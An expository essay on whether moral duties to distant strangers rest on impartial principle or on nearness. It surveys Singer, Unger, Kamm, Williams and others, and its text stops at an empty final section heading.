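# Moral concern for distant strangers: abstract principle or social closeness

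## The question, and what "near" and "ground" can mean

Most people think they should help a stranger in serious trouble, but they feel this duty far more strongly toward a stranger nearby than toward one in another country. Someone who finds a stranger collapsed on their doorstep will call an ambulance, wait until it comes and get to work late. An hour later the same person may read an email asking for fifty dollars to save a child's life in Yemen, and delete it. The philosopher Anna Hartford describes a similar pair of cases in *Fellow Strangers* (2021). We would think it depraved to ignore a starving person at the door, but we treat giving to the starving abroad as generosity that nobody can demand. Hartford calls this "the standard view", following the philosopher Frances Kamm.

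The standard view also applies beyond private giving. It implies that the nearest countries have the strongest duties to refugees, even when richer countries have more money and room. Moral and political philosophers have argued for half a century over whether the standard view is right. Cosmopolitans hold that every human being is owed moral concern by every other, across borders, and many of them think an impartial principle is enough to show this. Their opponents think obligations grow out of relationships, sympathy, exchange or common institutions, and extend to a stranger abroad only as far as those ties do.

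The debate often runs together three questions. One concerns the ground of an obligation: the fact that makes it true that someone owes something. Another concerns motive, or what moves people to help. The last concerns knowledge, or what lets them help well. On the doorstep all three have easy answers, which is why they are easy to confuse. With the email they come apart. A person may owe the fifty dollars and feel nothing, or feel a great deal and send the money to a charity that wastes it. (Whether anyone can know distant people well enough to help them is a dispute of its own.)

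*Special Obligations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example to separate the ground of a duty from what puts someone in a position to fulfil it. You are sitting in a bar and know that a man has slipped poison into your neighbour's drink. Only you are there and know, which puts you in a position to fulfil the duty to warn her. But according to the entry, the duty's ground is the kind of being she is, one who can reason and suffer, so anyone else with the same knowledge and chance to speak would have it too. By contrast, Soran Reader, whose view Hartford reports, counts physical presence as a real connection between two people, and so as a source of obligation.

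### Special obligations, general duties and impartiality

The duty to warn the woman in the bar is a general duty, one that a person has toward anyone simply as a person. A special obligation is a duty toward particular people, such as one's children, friends, fellow citizens or someone to whom one has made a promise, and the relation itself partly explains the duty. Partiality means giving more weight to some people because of one's relation to them. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes the partiality that morality permits from the partiality that it requires. If you could give either two units of happiness to an old friend or five to a stranger, either choice might be permissible. If your own child is drowning beside a stranger's child, most people think you must save yours.

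Impartiality is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* starts from Bernard Gert's formal definition, on which a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among her five children by giving them equal care, and impartial among the candidates by judging them on merit, which is a very different practice. Impartiality in this formal sense need not be moral, since a murderer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity is impartial with respect to their religion.

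Moral impartiality also requires that each person count as much as any other. An impartial principle, in the sense relevant to distant strangers, gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever and wherever the people are. This does not require treating everyone the same way. A court that sentenced every accused person to one year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them all alike but hardly as equals.

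Impartial principles and special obligations can coexist. In *Overriding Virtue*, Chappell (2019) defends impartial beneficence, the view that insofar as we help others, we should help as best we can, whether they are near or far. He allows for additional norms, including special duties to one's family. Lange describes a similar reply on behalf of special obligations, that someone who acquires a duty to a friend now owes the friend more and still owes everybody else as much as before. That is true of the duties, but when there is only enough time or money to help one person, the stranger goes without help.

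### Four kinds of nearness

"Near" also has several meanings. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, the psychologists Nagel and Waldmann point out that people who are physically close to someone in need usually also have direct information about the need, belong to the same group and have a better chance of helping. Separating these factors gives four kinds of nearness. Physical nearness is how close two people are in space. Social nearness is how strongly kinship, acquaintance, group membership or likeness ties them. Informational nearness is seeing or hearing the need oneself rather than learning of it from a report. Causal nearness is being able to help without too great a sacrifice and with a fair chance of success.

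To test whether any of these matters morally, philosophers use equalized cases, which are pairs of imagined cases that differ in only one feature. Suppose a guard sees on a video screen that a stranger is drowning in a swimming pool in the next room. The guard can press a button to release a float that will certainly save him, but pressing it costs the guard fifty dollars.

- Move the pool to another continent and keep the screen, the button, the price and the swimmer. Only physical distance has changed.
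- Put the pool back in the next room and make the swimmer the guard's brother. Only social distance has changed.
- Bring back the stranger and switch off the picture, so that the guard reads a line of text, every bit as reliable, reporting that a man is drowning. Only informational nearness has changed.
- Turn the picture on again, but let the float reach the swimmer one time in ten. Only causal nearness has changed.

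The *Special Obligations* entry describes a rescuer like this guard, someone far from a river who can save a drowning person by pushing a button. It concludes that this rescuer has the same duty as a bystander on the bank. If so, physical distance matters only through its effect on what we can do.

The doorstep and email cases, by contrast, differ in almost every way. The child in Yemen is thousands of miles away, probably shares no group with the reader, appears only in a written description, and can be helped only through a charity. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show which difference our judgement responds to, or which ought to count. Hartford gives reasons to think that the kinds of nearness can occur separately outside thought experiments. Telephones and the internet let people keep close relationships across oceans, and a traveller who meets an injured stranger in a foreign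 country seems to owe help just as he would at home. Money often does more good in a poor country than in a rich one, which can make the distant person causally nearer. Hartford also lists differences that often accompany nearness but are not kinds of it. The email went to thousands of other people who could pay, and it describes one death among a great many, so a gift feels futile, whereas an ambulance seems to solve the problem at the door.

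### The grounds on offer

The proposed grounds of obligation differ in how they treat these distances. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of the impartial principle, set out the view in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a pond, and Singer (2004) restates it. On this view, obligation depends on the person's need and what the helper would have to give up, and nobody's interests count for less because they are far away. Those who ground obligation in relationships say that a stranger abroad has a claim only if some tie, perhaps a thin one, already exists. A third proposal is sympathy, which David Hume and Adam Smith understood as the process by which another's feeling produces a like feeling in oneself. The difficulty is that sympathy comes most readily toward people close by. Theorists of mutual advantage trace obligation to agreements that leave each party better off than no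 agreement would, so it extends to distant people when there is something to gain from dealing with them. Others ground obligation in shared institutions, arguing that people who live under the same laws or trade under the same rules owe one another fair terms because they uphold those arrangements together.

### From what moves people to what they owe

Some of these grounds are closely related to human psychology, and there is plenty of psychological evidence. Experiments on social discounting, for example, measure how much less people will give up for another person as social distance grows. Some people conclude from this kind of evidence that we owe distant people less. Peterson (2015), in *Can One Love the Distant Other?*, notes that some statists, who deny that duties of justice are independent of national borders, rest their case partly on the limits of human empathy.

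A finding about people's motives does not by itself establish a conclusion about their duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls the missing step a bridging premise and illustrates it with a crew about to blow up a factory. A thermal monitor shows a body's heat inside. The chief should stop, but this follows only if we add a premise that everyone accepts without stating it, that one should not press a trigger that will kill an innocent person. In the same way, the finding that people care less about those far away leaves open whether they owe them less, unless a further premise connects the two. There are three serious candidates for that premise.

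**Ought implies can.** On this principle, a person ought to do something only if she can do it. James Griffin uses it to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. He argues that if human beings cannot care impartially, morality cannot demand it of them. Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, quotes Griffin's claim that "moral norms must be tailored to fit the human moral torso". Utilitarians may reply that their theory is a standard of right action, not a method for making decisions. Griffin thinks a standard permanently beyond our reach can play no role even as a standard.

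Stern answers that the best argument for the principle is that it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control, and that this shows only that *blame* implies can. An act may be wrong even if the agent is not at fault. Hartford gives the extreme example of parents in a cult whose leaders have manipulated them into poisoning their own children. We may hesitate to blame the parents, but the killing is still wrong. Stern concedes some force to the thought that a right act must be a duty for somebody, but holds that this could be a conceivable agent without our limitations. That preserves the impartial standard, but a duty that binds only imaginary beings does not require the reader of the email to do anything.

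A more modest reply, which does not depend on Stern's, is that "can" has more than one sense. Tilley (2025), in *Psychological Egoism and Ought-Implies-Can*, examines the theory that people can do only what they believe to be in their interest. In that theory, "can" means having every psychological state that the act requires. In "ought implies can", it means that the act is among one's options. A driver whose attention has lapsed momentarily lacks the beliefs she needs in order to brake for a red light, but she still ought to brake. Similarly, someone who feels nothing about the child in Yemen may still be able to send fifty dollars. Tilley accepts the weaker conclusion that if human nature did make some belief necessary for action, people would have no duty to act where neither good reasoning nor attention to the facts could bring them to that belief. An argument from "ought implies can"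 against a duty to help distant strangers would therefore have to show that helping them is out of reach in that strong sense. A measured decline in generosity does not show this, because people in the middle of the curve still give.

Bernard Williams (1979) argues in *Internal and external reasons* that **reasons must connect with something the agent cares about**. He means normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, rather than whatever in fact explains it. On his view, a person has such a reason only if the act would serve something in his "subjective motivational set", meaning his desires, loyalties, projects, and habits of feeling and evaluation, or something he could reach by deliberating from them. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army because his forefathers did. Owen hates everything about military life. If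 nothing he cares about supports enlisting, Williams says, his family's claim that he has a reason to enlist is false, or a misleading way of saying something else.

On Williams's account, a person's lack of concern for foreigners does not show that they have no reason or duty to help them. The set of motivations on which a person's reasons depend need not be selfish, and imagination and reflection can add to it or take things away. A desire based on a false belief may not give someone a reason to act. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, so someone who deletes an appeal because they wrongly believe the money never arrives may have had a reason to give all along. What people give in an experiment is poor evidence of what they would care about after thinking it through.

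Williams does not infer "no duty" from "no reason", since he does not assume that "there is a reason for him to" and "he ought to" are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes three attractive claims that cannot all be true: that our reasons depend on our desires, that if an act is wrong for someone then he has a reason not to do it, and that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever he wants. Ordering a genocide, for example, was surely wrong for Hitler even if it served his desires. Philippa Foot gave up the second claim, and anyone who follows her can agree with Williams about reasons and still keep the duty to distant strangers. *Internal Reasons and the Ought-Implies-Can Principle* interprets Williams as claiming that the absence of certain desires defeats a claim about reasons, but not that their presence establishes one. On that reading,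 finding that people care about their neighbours would not show that they have reason to favour them.

**Sentimentalism.** Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements rest on feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates four theses under that name, and a person can hold any one without the others. Feelings may explain why we make the moral judgements we do, be what those judgements consist in, be how we come to know moral truths, or be part of what makes moral judgements true. The last thesis bears directly on grounds. Evidence that feelings cause our moral opinions does not by itself show whether those opinions are correct.

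Even the thesis about truth is incomplete until we specify whose feelings count, and in what condition. Hume and Smith both saw that sympathy favours people close to us, and both thought moral judgement corrects for this, Hume by a "common point of view" and Smith by the reactions of an imagined impartial spectator. Michael Slote, a contemporary sentimentalist, corrects less. He ties obligation to fully developed human empathy, which he believes responds more strongly to an immediate need than to one known only by description, and concludes that we often have stronger obligations to meet nearer needs. Chappell objects that human empathy might have turned out to respond more strongly to people of one's own race, and that racism would still have been wrong. Whatever theory explains why could also be the true theory in our world, so it is unclear why we would need Slote's.

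Psychology can also bear on the dispute without any of these bridges, by casting doubt on the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as certain to save 200, people preferred it to a gamble by about three to one. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, the preference almost exactly reversed. A judgement that changes with the wording is weak evidence. If our indifference to the email came only from the dullness of a written appeal, it would also be weak evidence that we owe nothing. But the experiment cannot establish that vividness is as irrelevant as wording, because that is a moral judgement. Singer and his ally Peter Unger make that judgement. They regard the weaker pull of distant need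 as something like an optical illusion, and think we see clearly in the near case.

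## The argument from an impartial principle

Peter Singer wrote his defence of the impartial principle in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. The essay later inspired Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The organisation reprints the essay in full as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer's argument has four premises and a conclusion.

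1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to famine relief.
4. Much of what they buy instead, such as new clothes when the old ones are still warm, matters far less than a life.
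5. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

Most of the controversy concerns premise 2. In its strong version, a loss, however serious, excuses me from preventing something very bad only if it is about as bad as what I would prevent. Singer also offers a moderate version, on which any morally significant loss excuses me. He believes the strong version but thinks the moderate one is enough to settle the case of Bengal. He does not ask anyone to steal or kill for famine relief, because he counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice that excuses a person from helping.

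To support the principle, Singer describes a walker who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. The walker obviously ought to wade in, even though it means getting muddy clothes. The principle applies regardless of how far away the person in need is or how many other people could help. Singer concludes that a neighbour's child ten yards away has no stronger claim on him than an unknown Bengali ten thousand miles away.

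He defends the point about distance briefly. Nearness may make us more likely to help someone, he says, but this does not show that we ought to help that person rather than another. He adds that nobody who accepts "any principle of impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever" can discriminate against people merely because they are far away.

Singer concedes that we may be better placed to judge what people nearby need, and perhaps to provide it, which would be a reason to help them first. He thinks this may once have justified caring more about the poor of one's own town than about famine victims in India. In his view, fast transport and instant communication have removed that reason, since relief workers on the spot can now get help to refugees nearly as well as we could get it to a neighbour. His rejection of local preference therefore depends partly on a factual claim about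 how well relief agencies work. Where that claim is false, his own principle may imply that the money should go to the nearer person.

### The Bengal figures

Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the cost of developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, a little over £50 each, or about a pound a week. Aid from all sources came to about £65 million, enough for roughly seven weeks.

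Singer considers an argument that seems to limit what any one person owes. If everyone in circumstances like mine gave £5, the relief fund would have enough. I have no reason to give more than other people like me, so I need give only £5. Singer objects that the argument starts from what would happen if everyone gave, so it shows only that I would owe no more than £5 in that case. By his figures, the refugees' needs exceeded the aid by £399 million, which is £5 from each of about 80 million people. If only 8 million of them gave, the gap would still be £359 million, and another £5 from any one of them would keep a refugee alive for about five more weeks.

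The opposite worry is that if everyone gave to the limit, the fund would have far more than it could use. Singer answers that this could happen only if people gave simultaneously and without knowing what others were doing. Otherwise, later donors can see how much the fund still needs, and they owe no more than that. What one person owes therefore depends on what others do, even though the same principle applies to everyone.

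It may still seem unfair that generous people should have to make up for stingy ones. The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* tests this complaint with four drowning children and four adults. You save one child, another adult is saving two more, and the other two adults watch. You have done your share, but few people think you may now let the last child drown. The guide grants that the extra work is unfair to you, but letting the child die would be more unfair to her.

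### Unger's sedan and envelope

Someone can agree about the pond and still reject premise 2, because most people react quite differently to charity appeals. The philosopher Peter Unger thought general arguments alone would never resolve this stand-off, so in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) he tries to resolve it by comparing two cases.

In the Vintage Sedan, you have restored an old Mercedes, your one luxury. At a country crossroads you meet a man who has cut his leg badly while trespassing to watch birds. He will live, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away. His blood would ruin the leather seats, which would cost more than $5,000 to repair. You drive off and he loses the leg. In the Envelope, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100, and you correctly believe that without it more than thirty additional children will soon die. You throw the letter away,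 and they die.

Most people call the driver's conduct seriously wrong but see nothing wrong with throwing away the letter. Yet five features make throwing away the letter look worse. Helping would have cost a fiftieth as much. More than thirty people suffered instead of one, and they died rather than losing a leg. The children were not responsible for their situation, but the man was largely responsible for his and was hurt while trespassing.

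Unger's explanation is that we respond to how conspicuous a need is, meaning how strongly it attracts and holds our attention, not how clearly we perceive it. We can clearly see a shabby person lying in a gloomy New York street and hardly notice his need, but the same trouble in a well-dressed man in a pleasant place would alarm us. Unger argues that conspicuousness has almost no moral weight, so our lenient reaction to the Envelope is distorted, and our severe reaction to the Sedan shows what we really value.

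He supports this by changing one feature at a time. If the injured man is ten miles away, pleading over a CB radio, people still condemn the driver who turns the other way. They condemn the driver just as firmly if he is an American driving through South America and the injured man is Bolivian. But if you are staying at a beach compound in Haiti and ignore the UNICEF letter about children in the nearest town, most people excuse you, even though some of those children are a few feet away, just over the wall. Neither physical distance nor foreign nationality seems to explain the difference between the two original reactions.

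The evidence that most people react this way is thin. Unger occasionally and informally asked students, colleagues and friends. He hoped for proper experiments, but no graduate student would take them on. Psychologists have since run experiments of this sort on the pond case. Also, even if each feature makes no difference on its own, several together might, a question Unger says he must face. The man on the radio asks *you*, once, and his problem ends at the hospital, whereas the letter goes to a great many people and another will come next year. Someone who thinks these features matter together could accept all the reactions Unger reports and explain them without calling any of them a distortion.

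*Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* offers an explanation that condemns people less. Seeing a child drowning activates whatever concern we have, so walking past reveals an extreme lack of it. Ignoring a letter reveals much less. We can therefore blame the walker more than the person who discards the appeal, even if the two failures are equally serious mistakes. On this account, the common reaction to the Envelope is right about how much blame is deserved but wrong about the obligation.

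### Reaching the conclusion without utilitarianism

Singer is a utilitarian, but he does not use the premise that we must produce the most welfare overall. He quotes Thomas Aquinas, who was not a utilitarian, as saying that the rich owe their surplus to the poor by natural right. The main modern alternatives come from Kant and Thomas Nagel.

Kant held that a person may act on a maxim, the rule behind her action, only if she can will without contradiction that everyone act on it. Suppose her maxim is always to ignore other people's needs. If she wills it for everyone, she wills a world in which nobody will help her, though she may one day need help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality objects that willing this is imprudent but not contradictory. David Wiggins adds that the test seems to rule out plainly permissible acts, such as forgiving a debt out of generosity.

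Houston Smit and Mark Timmons therefore build on a different formula of Kant's, the command to treat humanity as an end in itself. They argue that all rational agents have the same dignity, so each of us must show positive concern for other people's needs. That includes the needs of the child in Yemen, whose dignity does not depend on where she lives. But Kant's duty of beneficence is imperfect, so we need not do everything we can to help. The duty condemns total indifference to people abroad, though it is less clear that it condemns a woman who gives generously every year to her local hospital and never sends anything overseas.

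Nagel starts from the fact that people can step back from their own position and think of themselves as one person among billions. From that impersonal standpoint, my good matters no more than anyone else's, because the standpoint leaves out the fact that it is mine. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had argued the same and added that a rational being is bound to aim at everyone's good. Nagel accepts that everyone's good matters equally but doubts that this settles what we should do, since each of us also has our own life to lead. He thinks morality has partial and impartial elements and that neither reduces to the other.

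Nagel's view supports a weaker duty than Singer's. But the personal side of Nagel's view protects a person's own projects and attachments, and a stranger two streets away is no more part of those than a stranger in Yemen. Unless someone has made their town or country one of their central commitments, Nagel gives them little reason to prefer the nearer stranger.

### From treating like cases alike to equal weight

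When Singer appeals to "impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever", he groups together ideas with different consequences. Formal impartiality requires us to treat like cases alike and to judge ourselves by the standards we apply to others. Substantive impartiality adds a claim about which cases are alike. In the dispute over distant strangers, the claim is that a relationship to the person in need is not a relevant difference.

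A person can satisfy the formal requirement and reject the substantive one. For example, a Norwegian who accepts the rule that everybody should help compatriots before foreigners can say that Yemenis should put Yemenis first, so she makes no exception in her own favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a racist who thinks that the welfare of one race matters more and that everyone, including the people he despises, ought to agree. His judgement is universalizable in the minimal sense. So Singer's argument about distance succeeds only if impartiality already rules out giving weight to relationships, which his opponents deny. Raymond Gastil complained in 1975 that Singer never seriously engaged with any theory on which some obligations are not universal.

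One way to strengthen the test is to ask whether people would still accept a rule in someone else's position. The racist would almost certainly fail, and the Norwegian might too if she imagined herself hungry in Yemen. But hardly any moral judgement would pass from every position. An embezzler in prison, for example, may well reject the rule that put him there. According to the encyclopedia, most moral philosophers doubt that anyone can derive such a demanding form of impartiality from a merely formal requirement. Singer's early answer, in a postscript that Giving What We Can reprints, was that the idea of a moral judgement inherently involves some impartiality. That is widely accepted, but the impartiality might be only formal.

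Singer gives a better answer later, in *Outsiders*. He says that as far as he knows nobody disputes his claim about distance in itself, although Frances Kamm does, and that the real argument is about special obligations. He begins with special obligations that people in other times found obvious. Sidgwick's summary of Victorian opinion runs from parents and children through friends and neighbours to fellow countrymen, and then to members of one's own race. The strength of the Victorians' feelings did not justify their racial preference, so the strength of ours cannot justify a preference for compatriots. To decide which feelings to trust, Singer proposes asking whether accepting a special duty does more good than harm when we count everyone's interests equally.

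Partiality towards one's own children can be justified impartially. Singer cites the early Israeli kibbutzim, some of which raised all the children together and frowned on parents who showed special affection for their own. Mothers crept into the communal nursery at night to hold their sleeping children. Suppressing such love would take coercion, make parents feel guilty and probably give the children worse care. Partiality towards friends is justified because few people can live well without friendship, and gratitude is justified because it encourages people to cooperate. Duties to neighbours are justified only to the extent that living nearby leads to friendship and mutual help, which in many suburbs it does only a little. Racial preference is not justified, since it has caused enormous harm and people can be taught out of it.

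Preference for compatriots mostly fails too. Robert Goodin defended it as an efficient way of assigning each person a protector, but Singer replies that efficiency now favours sending money abroad, where $1,000 may be three times the average annual income. He gives some weight to Christopher Wellman's argument that inequality within a society does particular harm, for instance by undermining political equality. That may justify more concern about inequality at home than across the world, but it does not justify relieving relative poverty at home before absolute poverty abroad.

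Bernard Williams thought that this way of defending love gives people "one thought too many". He held that we should visit a friend in hospital because he is our friend, without first working out whether the visit does the most good. Singer agrees about the visit. He follows R. M. Hare in distinguishing the habits that guide everyday conduct from the critical reflection we use to decide which habits to keep. Singer replies that Williams has one thought too few if he never reflects in that way, because he then cannot explain why loyalty to friends is acceptable and loyalty to race is not.

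Singer's argument challenges anyone who relies on intuition alone, but it does not prove the substantive principle, because his test already counts everyone's interests equally. An opponent may propose a different test, such as whether the relationship is itself valuable, and racial solidarity might fail that test too. Singer's defence of the family also depends on facts about human nature. If painless training could remove parental love without harming children, then by his test we should apparently use it, and many people will feel that this misses why parents owe something to their children.

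### How much the principle demands

Under the strong version, we must go on giving until another gift would cause as much suffering to ourselves or our dependants as it relieved. Singer accepts that this would bring a donor close to the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee, and that people in rich countries ought to be working full time to relieve suffering. He does not see why these demands count against his principle rather than against our habits, though many philosophers take them as proof that the argument has gone wrong. Since most people are self-interested to some degree, he expects them to fall short of what they ought to do.

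Critics also say that an impartial morality rests on a misunderstanding of human motives, which are strongest towards family and friends. Singer replies that this argument would cancel duties to compatriots as well as foreigners, because outside wartime and other national crises, most people feel little natural affection for compatriots they have never met. He adds that it is consistent to say that everyone ought to do something and that most people certainly won't. Reporters found that he was paying for home care for his mother, who had dementia, and accused him of breaking his own rule. He answered that if the money could clearly have done more good elsewhere, he was doing wrong, but that his failure to do what he should doesn't affect whether he should do it.

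There is also a practical worry that people who hear impossible demands will give up on morality. In 1972 Singer thought this unlikely, and argued that what people find possible depends on what others do. Where giving away 5 per cent of one's income counts as very generous, a proposal to give half sounds absurd. By 2004 he allowed that if preaching a demanding morality does have worse results, we should preach a milder one in public while knowing that the demanding one is true. This is uncomfortable for a theory meant to establish what people owe, since the public would be taught that they owe less.

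The moderate version avoids much of this, because ruining one's life is certainly a morally significant loss. Singer claimed that it would still require people in rich countries to give away enough to slow the consumer society, and perhaps to end it. The philosopher John Arthur objected that someone could sincerely regard fashionable clothes as morally significant. In his postscript, Singer conceded that such a person is not obviously irrational, and that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to escape. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* supplies a test Singer could have used, which is to ask the person whether they would sooner watch a child drown than give up the clothes.

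A harder problem is that small sacrifices add up. Giving up one second of life is trivial, but giving up every second, one at a time, means giving up everything. The guide concludes that we should look at whole patterns of sacrifice, which leaves people plenty of room for the projects they care about most. Ordinary practice is still wrong by this standard, since someone who halved their spending on an expensive hobby might keep most of the enjoyment and save many lives over several years.

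In the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *More Drowning Children*, Scott Alexander imagines that you inherit a cabin beside a river that carries a drowning child past every hour or so. He thinks most people would excuse you for letting the thirty-seventh child go by, but not for refusing, years later in your home town, to save a single child at ten times the trouble. He argues that these reactions mostly follow what makes a person look good, since a first rescue earns credit and a thirty-seventh earns hardly any. He thinks it is a serious error to treat them as a guide to what we owe.

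Alexander asks instead what people would agree to before they knew who they were going to be, an idea he takes from John Rawls. He thinks they would all promise a modest part of their income to a common fund, and would appoint whoever was closest to act in emergencies that the fund could not reach in time. Nearness matters here only for assigning the work, much as a police force sends the nearest officer. Because no such fund exists, Alexander considers it virtuous, but not obligatory, to give as though it did. Like Singer, he starts from an impartial standpoint, but he concludes that the duty to give is much weaker.

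In *Distant Strangers*, Lichtenberg (2014) thinks the debate has reached an impasse, with one side demanding too much of ordinary people and the other too little. She accepts serious limits on what morality can demand but still holds that reducing poverty is a moral imperative, and she looks to psychology for ways to get people to help without relying so heavily on their virtue.

### Foreignness as a bias

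On the impartial account, how foreign someone seems has no effect on what we owe them. A reader who finds the child in Yemen strange owes her as much as one who once lived in her village, if both can help her equally well. Like Unger's conspicuousness, perceived foreignness changes our reactions but not our duties. It may lessen blame, if ignoring a need that seems remote shows less indifference than ignoring one in plain view.

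Unger compares the person who throws away the UNICEF letter with an ordinary slaveholder in the American South. The slaveholder saw no conflict between his values and his actions, partly because so many pleasant people around him did the same. His failure to see a conflict was no evidence that none existed. Unger thinks we should be similarly suspicious of our own ease about distant deaths.

An impartialist can still have practical reasons to make distant people seem less foreign. Information alone persuades few people to give. Unger reports that in 1993 the US Committee for UNICEF sent appeals almost every month to more than 450,000 people, chosen because they had responded to humanitarian appeals more than most, and that each time slightly under 1 per cent gave anything. If a photograph or a child's name gets more people to give, the impartial principle supports using it, though trials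 are needed to find out whether such methods, or Singer's own arguments, raise donations. The same principle would count against a sympathetic portrait that drew money away from people in greater need who were harder to portray. In the longer term, Singer places his hope in education. He wants parents to teach their children that others need far more than they do, and he says we have scarcely begun to teach people to take a wider and more generous view.

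## Whether physical distance matters in itself

Frances Kamm disputes Singer's claim that distance in itself is irrelevant. She holds that we can have a stronger duty to help a stranger in danger because he is physically near. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) notes that the dispute is only about helping strangers. Nobody thinks it is less wrong to injure someone in Peru than someone across the street, or that a promise to a friend lapses when the friend moves abroad.

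### Kamm's two ponds

Kamm argues from equalized cases. The lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* quote the best-known pair from her book *Intricate Ethics*.

- **Near Alone.** A visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond in which many children are drowning. Only she sees them, and she can save just one. To do it she must put the $500 in her pocket into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out.
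- **Far Alone.** The visitor knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the same foreign country. Only she knows, and again she can save just one, by putting $500 into a machine that is certain to work.

The details rule out other explanations. The children are foreigners to her in both cases, and the price and the chance of success are the same. A machine does the rescuing, so she doesn't have to wade or travel. Nobody else can help, so she can't leave it to others. Many children are drowning in both places, so neither rescue gives her the satisfaction of having solved the whole problem.

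Kamm judges that the visitor has a strong obligation in Near Alone but not in Far Alone. She notes that the cases still differ in salience as well as distance, since the visitor sees the near children but only knows about the far ones. So she considers other versions in which the need is equally salient in both places. Her judgement stays the same, and she concludes that "it is nearness and not salience that gives rise to our intuition".

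According to Kamm's principle of contextual interaction, a feature can make a moral difference in one setting and none in another. Being first in the queue, for example, settles who gets the last loaf in a bakery, but not which patient an emergency doctor should treat first. The guard who can save a swimmer by pressing a button seems to have the same duty whether the pool is next door or on another continent. Kamm can accept that, because it shows only that distance makes no difference in that setting. Her own claim needs just one properly equalized pair of cases in which nearness strengthens the duty, whereas the claim that distance never matters has to hold for every pair.

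The principle also makes Kamm's view hard to refute. Someone could defend the relevance of almost any feature by saying that it matters in some settings, so she needs to explain why nearness matters where it does. Kamm accepts this, since she thinks intuitions about cases justify a principle only if we can find a morally significant idea behind them.

### Why nearness might count

Kamm looks for that idea in the agent's own perspective. She thinks each of us has a moral prerogative to give our own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. Thomas Nagel thinks something similar, but his view gives a person little reason to prefer a stranger two streets away to one in Yemen. Kamm suggests that if I use the prerogative and live from my own perspective, I may also have a duty to take care of what is associated with me, such as my belongings or the area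 around me, and this could give me such a reason. The University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* says that what is close "looms larger" to a human being, and that if we act from that perspective we acquire strong duties to people near us.

The weak point is the step from a permission to a duty. The perspective explains why the near child gets my attention, but it is less clear why I owe more to whatever gets my attention. Many people also give special attention to their compatriots, and some to their own race. Kamm would have to explain why physical nearness creates duties when shared nationality and race don't. The duty is also conditional, because a person who never gave her own interests extra weight would not acquire it, although she would still have Singer's reason to save the child. Kamm offers the duty only as a possibility.

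Kamm also argues that the usual discussion covers only the distance between the helper and the person in need, although a helper can be near to or far from other things too. Suppose a woman in Oslo can use her phone to start a boat she owns in Manila, ten yards from a drowning man. If it is enough that her means of helping are near him, she may have the strong duty that Kamm gives the visitor at the pond, even though she is thousands of miles away. Someone whose company has a warehouse of medicine in a poor country might then have strong duties to the people around it, without ever having been there.

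*Obligations of Nearness* (Orsi, 2008) objects that comparing cases cannot show the relevance of distance in itself, and that nearness cannot play the role Kamm gives it. Orsi borrows the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between several ways a fact can bear on what we have reason to do. A fact can count directly in favour of an act, as a man's drowning counts in favour of pulling him out. It can enable another fact to count, as my being able to swim does. Or it can strengthen an existing reason, as the absence of other helpers does.

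Orsi argues that nearness doesn't directly give people nearby a special reason to help that everyone else lacks, and that it doesn't strengthen the duty we already have towards strangers in general. The remaining possibility is that nearness matters only because it puts us in a position to help, and Singer has no reason to disagree with that.

If I am the only person who can help a man and I do nothing, he dies, whereas if there are other helpers, he may not. My distance from him makes no difference to what happens to him when the rescue machine works equally well at any range. This difference is relevant if Kamm's defenders ask why being near can't strengthen a reason to help when being the only helper can.

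The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds a different significance in nearness. He reads the parable of the Good Samaritan, which Jesus tells in answer to the question "Who is my neighbour?" Robbers leave a man half dead on the road to Jericho. A priest and a Levite, who belong to his own people, walk by. A Samaritan, whose people were hostile to the man's, stops and looks after him. On Waldron's reading, a neighbour is someone we come upon, wherever he lives and whatever community he belongs to. This separates physical from social nearness, since the wounded man is a social stranger to the Samaritan and still has a claim on him. But it also puts the emphasis on encounter rather than distance. A man trapped under rubble ten feet below an unsuspecting pedestrian is very near, yet the pedestrian has not come upon him. The parable tells us not to pass by people we come upon, but it leaves open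 what we owe to those we never encounter.

According to Hartford, Fiona Woollard thinks that morality requires even costly help from anyone who is "personally involved" in a crisis. Being physically near is enough for personal involvement, but so is meeting the victim or being the only person able to help. Woollard therefore agrees with Kamm that nearness can create a strict duty. But by this standard the visitor in Far Alone is also personally involved, because nobody else can save those children, so she would have to pay the $500.

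### What people judge when only distance changes

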